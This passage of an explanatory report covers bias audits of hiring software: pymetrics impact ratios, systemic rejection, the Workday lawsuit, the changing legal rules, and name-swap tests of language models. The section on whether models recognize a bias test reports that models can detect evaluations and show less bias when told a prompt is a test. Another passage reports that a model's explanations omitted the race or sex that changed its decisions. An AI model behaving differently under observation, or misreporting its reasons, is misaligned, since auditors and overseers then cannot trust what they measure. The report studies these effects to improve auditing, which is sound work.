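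Pooling by occupation also hides most of this. Among the named occupational groups, only architecture and engineering had an average ratio below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and it had ten or fewer tested positions for each. Splitting applicants by sex alone showed adverse impact on women in only 17 positions and on men in one, but 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women.

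The position-level figures are less exact than they look. The correction for false alarms applies to whether there is any gap, not to whether the true ratio is below 0.8, so a position with a true ratio of 0.85 can be listed by chance. Comparing each group with the group that had the highest rate in that position also pushes ratios down when numbers are small. White applicants have the highest pooled rate, but their average ratio across positions is only 0.96. For Black applicants the average is 0.84, and some of the drop from the pooled ratio of 0.90 is probably due to this effect.

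Race is also missing for about 60% of applicants, and fewer than half of the 1,746 positions could be tested for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the affected positions and people, which is likely for the totals. The percentages could be too high or too low, because applicants who report their race may differ from those who don't, and employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race. Many of the applicants also lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal role.

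Even so, 82 positions is far too many for these problems to explain, given that the same tests flagged four for white applicants. This does not show that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not say whether the games predicted it or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. They also do not explain why models trained to avoid adverse impact produced it. One plausible reason is that a model balanced on the people used to test it may not be balanced on the people who later apply.

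These results matter for New York's law because a vendor in pymetrics's position could pool its clients' data, as the city's own example does, and publish a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators require the calculation for each position. But many positions attract too few applicants to test, so a sensible audit would report both the pooled ratio and the ratio for each position, along with the number of people included in each.

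### Systemic rejection

When many employers use one vendor, the same person may be turned away everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when an applicant gets no recommendation from any position they apply to. Some people will be that unlucky even if every decision is independent, so the researchers compare the observed rate with a baseline. For someone who applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to s_k, the baseline is

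(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

averaged over applicants. If two jobs each recommend half of their applicants, independent decisions would reject 25% of people from both. If both jobs use the same model, the figure is 50%, because the second application merely repeats the first.

Pymetrics used 42 models for positions at more than one company, but few applicants encountered the same model twice. More often, different models scored the same game results, because the company stored an applicant's results and reused them for 330 days. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by all four. If each position had rejected the average share of 41.8% and the decisions had been independent, about 3% would have been rejected by all four. The paper's baseline uses each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate of rejection from every position exceeded that baseline at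 every number of applications.

Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, about 21 (4%) got no recommendation. This group is small, and 84% of all applicants applied only once. The evidence for the pattern is still strong because it also appears among the roughly 505,000 people who applied two, three or four times.

Without a measure of applicants' quality, it is unclear how much of the excess at pymetrics comes from the shared vendor. The researchers compared it with Kline and colleagues' experiment with fictitious applications, where rejections closely matched the independent baseline, and they suggest that the excess may be a distinctive feature of centralized screening. But Kline's team had designed its résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers who never shared any software would still tend to reject the same weak candidates.

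The researchers simulated how applicants could reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere. They had pymetrics score 939 people with 495 of its models, and each person was recommended by at least 52 of them. But when the simulation limited people to positions connected with the ones they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent of one another.

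Group metrics can't detect whether the same people are being rejected by every employer. If every employer used the same model, and it recommended 58% of each group, every impact ratio would be 1.0, but the model would reject the same 42% of people everywhere. Measuring this harm requires following individuals across employers, which usually only the vendor can do.

### Mobley v. Workday

A California lawsuit concerns whether a vendor can be liable for the combined effect of its clients' screening. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through the software and getting none. Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that some rejections arrived within hours. Mobley's résumé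 lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which could reveal his race even if the software doesn't collect that information directly.

In July 2024 the court dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination against Workday but let the disparate impact claims proceed on an "agency" theory, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). Under that theory, a vendor that carries out part of an employer's hiring can be liable as the employer's agent. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective action over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

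The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and moved to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments:

- The case concerns three features, built by two companies on different data, which each customer switches on and configures for itself. Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so liability could only be judged job by job.
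- For most of the 15,000 people there is no evidence that the features ever scored them.
- The records handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and the expert declined to give an opinion on causation.
- Plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is statistically weak. People who join a lawsuit about rejection will report rejection wherever they applied, so their accounts can't show whether the features changed anyone's chances. Comparing selection rates for all applicants, with and without the features, would be more informative.

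The first argument is harder to answer. Researchers want job-level figures because pooling can hide adverse impact, as the pymetrics finding showed. Workday also wants job-level proof, but its reason is that thousands of separate questions are hard to try as one case. If the court agrees, an applicant could have good evidence about one job and no affordable way to use it. A pooled ratio would suit a class action better, but pymetrics's pooled ratio was 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold and so would not have indicated adverse impact.

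Missing age data is a problem for audits in general. Local Law 144 covers sex, race and ethnicity, so the audits it requires would not cover age or disability even if every employer complied. The court has not ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates. It will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### The federal retreat

While that case moved forward, the federal government was abandoning disparate impact, the doctrine behind it. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its Title VI rules, which cover federally funded programmes. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC, asked the department whether the commission's application of disparate impact under Title VII was constitutional.

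The Office of Legal Counsel replied in an opinion on 9 June 2026 that it was not. It argued that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results, and that the government may not push private employers to do what it may not do itself. It also argued that because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, an employer that can be liable for the effect alone will watch its racial numbers and adjust its decisions to fix them, as New Haven did when it threw out the firefighters' examination in *Ricci*. To avoid this, the Office interpreted Title VII as forbidding only practices whose effects strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

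That reading would change the usual three-step case in three ways. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The plaintiff would have to prove that the practice, not an outside factor, caused the gap, and would in every case have to produce specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. The opinion also declares the Uniform Guidelines' rules on validity studies unlawful.

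The behaviour the opinion warns about has occurred in practice, since pymetrics constrained its models to keep impact ratios up. By the opinion's logic, even race-neutral steps count as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter "racial balance". A vendor could be accused of intentional discrimination if it adjusts its models for that reason, and could face a suit like Mobley's if it doesn't.

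The legal reading is more doubtful. The company in *Griggs* lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The 1991 act makes the employer "demonstrate" business necessity, and presuming that tests are job related shifts most of that burden back to the plaintiff, much as *Wards Cove* had done. *Ricci* itself can be read as evidence against the opinion, because the Court's ruling for the firefighters showed that existing law already punishes employers who overreact to a ratio. A footnote in the opinion argues that the pressure to overreact remains.

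Such an opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts or end private suits such as Mobley's. The guidelines were still in effect when the office issued the opinion. The EEOC has also moved to rescind the guidelines and to end the annual EEO-1 reports, in which companies with at least 100 employees list their workers by race, sex and job category. The reports do not cover applicants, so they could not have revealed the gaps at pymetrics. But Local Law 144 takes its racial categories from the reports, and without them regulators would lose a rough way to find employers worth investigating.

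### State and European rules

States have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that discriminates against a protected group, even unintentionally. California's rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They also make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. A Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October 2026 bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

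Unlike New York City, which requires a number but attaches no consequence to it, Illinois attaches consequences to discriminatory effects without prescribing how to quantify them. Lawyers and experts will therefore have to argue over the unit of analysis and the comparison group in each case. California's requirement to keep data may matter most in practice, since many disputes over hiring software, including the one over ages at Workday, depend on records that nobody has.

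The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine training data for biases likely to cause discrimination, keep technical records and arrange for human oversight. Bommasani and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission had already proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

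The act sets no impact ratio, so a provider could satisfy it with pooled figures, job-level figures or another metric. American audits often lack demographic data. For example, pymetrics's records lacked the race of about 60% of applicants. The act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when they cannot otherwise detect and correct bias, but someone still has to collect the data.

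## Testing language models with names and résumés, 2023 to 2026

Pymetrics built a separate model for each job, but an employer can now give a résumé to a general-purpose language model and ask whether to interview the applicant. An outside auditor usually has no applicants and no record of past decisions, and so has no selection rates to compare. Auditors have instead borrowed the method of correspondence studies. They keep the résumé fixed, change the name or another cue, and compare the model's answers.

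Models can also respond to cues other than names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* cites an internal Amazon recruiting tool, reported in 2018, that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's".

### Measuring the difference

Suppose a model reads 1,000 résumés twice, once with a White-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding name. It recommends both versions of 500 résumés, neither version of 400, only the White version of 60 and only the Black version of 40. The selection rate is 56% for White-sounding names and 54% for Black-sounding names, a gap of two percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.96. Changing the name changes the decision for 100 of the 1,000 résumés, a flip rate of 10%.

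Only the 100 résumés whose decisions flipped can show the direction of any bias. McNemar's test, a significance test for paired decisions, compares the 60 that flipped one way with the 40 that flipped the other. The test statistic is (|60 − 40| − 1)² / 100 = 3.6, just below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

If the model gives scores, the auditor compares the groups' average scores. If it ranks several candidates at once, the auditor counts how often each group comes first, which is called its top-rank share.

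### Findings from 2024

In March 2024 Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti of Bloomberg reported that GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's most widely used model, favoured some groups' names strongly enough to fail benchmarks for job discrimination (quoted in FlowingData, *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings*, 2024). For each of four jobs, they had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical résumés, gave each one a name from a different combination of race and sex, and asked GPT-3.5 to rank them 1,000 times. For a software engineering job, GPT-3.5 ranked Black women's names first 11% of the time, 36% less often than the most favoured group's, which gives an impact ratio of 0.64.

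With eight groups, a model that ranked résumés at random 1,000 times would typically fail the four-fifths rule, because the ratio of the lowest top-rank share to the highest would be about 0.78. In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, a post on a recruiting company's blog, Lerner ran significance tests on Bloomberg's published counts. GPT-3.5's top-rank shares differed significantly between groups for financial analysts and HR specialists, but not for software engineers or retail managers. GPT-4's did not differ significantly for any job. Lerner's conclusion that ChatGPT "isn't racist" ignores the GPT-3.5 results for financial analysts and HR specialists. Bloomberg's percentages for software engineers and Lerner's test also can't both describe the same rankings, because shares of 11% and about 17% in 1,000 rankings would differ significantly.

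In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They compared 554 résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, selected the most similar 10% of résumés, and checked whether each group's names appeared equally often. White-associated names were selected significantly more often in 85.1% of tests, and Black-associated names in 8.6%. When the tests compared Black men's names with White men's names, the White men's names were selected more often every time.

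These percentages count significant tests and don't measure how large the gaps were. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data to calculate impact ratios for one of the models, using the top 50 places and only men's names. The ratios averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.04 to 1.0. They were below 0.8 in 55% of cases and below 0.67 in 21%.

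Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) found the opposite with real teaching applications in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They took 801 applications to a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. They made eight versions of each, changing names, pronouns and other signs of race and sex, and asked eight models for a hiring score from 1 to 5. The models generally scored women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones, with gaps that Gaebler and colleagues call moderate. The pattern remained in GPT-3.5 when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

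### Tests of newer models

Studies in 2023 had found that a sentence telling the model not to discriminate removed most bias in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this, then made the task more realistic by adding Meta's name, its location and a description of its culture. Even with the instruction still in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all recommended Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same résumé. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all settings, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

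Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either.

They also edited the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. At each layer they found the direction u in which activations differed most consistently between groups, and moved each activation v to the midpoint b between the groups:

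v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The edit reduced gaps to below 2.5 points. The researchers had found the direction in other texts using explicit signs of race, but the edit also reduced a gap caused by membership of a college's alumni network. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college and not just judging its prestige.

In the widest comparison of models, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of invented profiles, matched to real entry-level job postings, and asked for a yes or no. GPT-3.5, from 2023, had a yes rate 2.1 percentage points higher for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones, about the gap that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while ten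 of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women.

Gao and colleagues attribute the change to how companies train models after the initial training on text. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023. The newest model they tested was from April 2026, and they switched off reasoning for the GPT-5 models, which employers might not do.

In a third recent study, the models favoured men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate each candidate's salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the wording differed as well as the names, with men described as "decisive" where women were described as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied the wording and the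 names separately. Male-coded wording always raised the estimate. A male name, title and pronoun raised it in three models when the prompt described the model as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when the prompt described it as a senior HR expert.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Material | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Invented résumés | Rank eight candidates | Depends on the job |
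| Wilson and Caliskan | Anonymized résumés | Measure similarity to a job description | White and male names |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real applications | Score from 1 to 5 | Women and minorities |
| Karvonen and Marks | Résumés and company details | Interview or not | Black and female candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | Invented profiles | Interview or not | White and male names in GPT-3.5; Black and female names, or neither, in later models |
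| Keita and colleagues | Anonymized résumés with added wording | Estimate a salary | Men |

GPT-3.5 gave a different result in each of the four studies here that tested it. It favoured women and minorities among the teaching applicants, White and male names in the invented profiles, men in the salary estimates, and different groups for different jobs in Bloomberg's rankings. The studies' different methods are a more likely cause than differences between the several versions OpenAI released under that name. The age of the model still matters, because Gao and colleagues got different results from different models with the same prompt.

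The choice of names can reverse a test's result. Wilson and Caliskan's main test used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to match the American population. With equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), their summary for policymakers, omits this reversal. Both choices are reasonable, because names in proportion to the population show what real applicants might face, while equally common names come closer to isolating race.

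Rarity matters partly because models process text in pieces called tokens. A common name may be a single token, while a rare one may be split into several and appears less often in the model's training data. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) therefore recommends checking that a model can process two names equally well before interpreting any difference between them. A résumé with no name is another useful control, because it can reveal effects that a comparison of men with women would miss. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score whenever the résumé had a name, whether male or female.

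The studies may conflict because they tested different types of model. Gaebler and colleagues tested chat models, whose makers train them to give acceptable answers, while Wilson and Caliskan tested models that only measure similarity. The use of real résumés does not explain the conflict by itself, since studies that used them found gaps in both directions.

Ranking can turn tiny differences in score into large gaps between groups, as in the earlier list of six applicants. In Wilson and Caliskan's data, even résumés from the right occupation were on average only 0.04 more similar to the job description than résumés from the wrong occupation, on a scale from −1 to 1.

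In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine models pairs of résumés to choose between, one with a paragraph hinting at the candidate's background and one without. When the prompt forbade ties, the results implied an impact ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo candidates. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs as ties. The forced choices mostly went to whichever candidate came first, and résumés with a paragraph containing no ethnic hints did better than those with any other paragraph. When models scored each résumé alone, any common effect of ethnicity was below 0.13 points out of 100.

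Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 figure spurious, and it is poor evidence that the models rated minority candidates lower. But an employer with one interview to offer also has to break ties, and if its software breaks them in favour of one group, that group gets more interviews. Auditors should therefore ask the model for the same kind of answer the employer will use, and shuffle the order of candidates.

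The result can also depend on what the model is asked. A salary estimate is a prediction about a labour market in which men earn more, so a model can estimate higher salaries for men and still favour women in interview decisions without contradiction.

### Short benchmarks and realistic tasks

Developers often test for bias with short questions. The Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, describes two people and asks, for example, which one committed a crime. When the text doesn't say, the right answer is "unknown". *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten leading models. On BBQ and one similar test, the models mostly answered "unknown" or "equal", so their scores barely differed. The other eight tests, including one on hiring, all found gender bias about occupations but ranked the models differently.

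A good BBQ score is therefore weak evidence about hiring. Karvonen and Marks also found that models that passed a simple résumé test failed it when the prompt included a company description. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sorokovikova and co-authors that found negligible bias in benchmark answers but pronounced bias in salary negotiation advice.

Some bias benchmarks may not measure bias. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Bias benchmarks with the same design gave similar rankings even when they concerned different groups. The rankings from one bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, closely tracked those from tests of knowledge. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from facts that include race and sex, and its predictions are checked for demographic parity. Because incomes differ between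 groups, a model that predicts them accurately will fail that check.

### Whether models recognize a bias test

Language models may recognize two nearly identical résumés with different names as a test, because their training data includes research that uses this method. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), researchers told models to select one of two people in hiring and housing cases. The models still judged the two equal in 1,437 answers, 46% of which mentioned demographics or discrimination. Those answers show that the models picked up on how the candidates differed, although a careful recruiter might say the same without suspecting a test.

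Other studies show that models can detect tests in general. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of each of six models. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was "part of a model evaluation" sharply reduced their bias, but the task involved bets and donations, not hiring.

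Together, these findings make it plausible that name tests understate bias, but they don't show by how much. An auditor could find out by adding the same sentence to half of the résumé prompts. A better protection is to give the model one candidate at a time, mixed in with ordinary applications, so that the matched pair never appears together.

### Language models as recommenders

People also ask language models which jobs to apply for. Keita and colleagues had each model recommend ten ranked job titles for every version of a résumé. They compared lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of titles on both lists divided by the number of distinct titles across the two. For GPT-4o-mini, the top five titles for the male and female versions had an average similarity of 0.37, meaning they shared fewer than three titles on average.

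A model may give different lists when asked the same question twice, so low overlap alone is not evidence of bias. An auditor has to compare it with the overlap between repeated answers to the same question and check whether one group gets worse jobs. Keita and colleagues found only a small tilt towards management jobs for men. They also cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and co-authors in which models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English.

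Many job sites use embedding models to match people with vacancies. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) audited these models with two tests, one using stereotyped sentences and the other using real biographies. In preliminary results, one family of models appeared to pass one test and fail the other. None of these studies measured which vacancies real users saw, so they cannot show how much exposure employers or applicants gain or lose.

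### Auditing single decisions

Jay Barach's *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* proposes testing every decision separately, to find out whether a protected trait changed that applicant's result. The auditor replaces the applicant's protected traits, and close stand-ins for them, with those of the advantaged group, runs the system again, and calculates

Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

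where s(x) is the original score and s(x′) the new one. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, the auditor flags the decision for a person to review.

Barach tried this on a simple model that predicts high incomes from census data, as a stand-in for hiring software. The change reversed 8.0% of 14,653 decisions, but only about 130, or 0.9% of all decisions, were rejections that became acceptances. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of those rejections, compared with 6% when reviewers picked people by group. However, reviewers don't need to search for these rejections, because running the system twice already identifies all of them.

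The explanations are less reliable than the flags. One woman's score rose 38 points, from 28 to 66, when the traits changed, but the three reasons listed for the rise add up to only 21.5 points. Reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.08 to 0.45. The ratio stayed far below 0.8 because education and working hours also differ between the sexes.

Counting flips can expose instability in a language model's answers that comparing group rates misses. In Gao and colleagues' test, one small Llama model gave different answers to 15.2% of the matched pairs, but its racial gap was only 3.0 points because most of the flips went in opposite directions and cancelled out. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found similar instability when models summarized résumés. Changing the name affected the evaluations of the candidate, while the factual parts stayed stable.

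Changing the name on a résumé can change a model's decision for reasons other than race. Suppose that replacing one White-sounding name with another changes 12% of decisions, and replacing it with a Black-sounding name changes 15%. Most of the changes in the second case would then reflect sensitivity to names in general, and an auditor couldn't tell which applicants lost out because of race. An auditor should therefore try several names from each group for every applicant and compare how often each set succeeds. If an applicant is accepted under 18 of 20 White-sounding names and 6 of 20 Black-sounding ones, there is good evidence that the name's racial association mattered.

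Changing the name also leaves other clues to a candidate's background in place. Chen and Xiao's models identified that background from prose about activities and interests 76% of the time, even with no name and identical language skills. Some unequal effects don't depend on such clues. If a model rejects everyone with a career break, changing a woman's name to a man's will never alter the decision, so the flip rate will be zero. The model may still reject far more women than men, which only a comparison of selection rates among real applicants would reveal.
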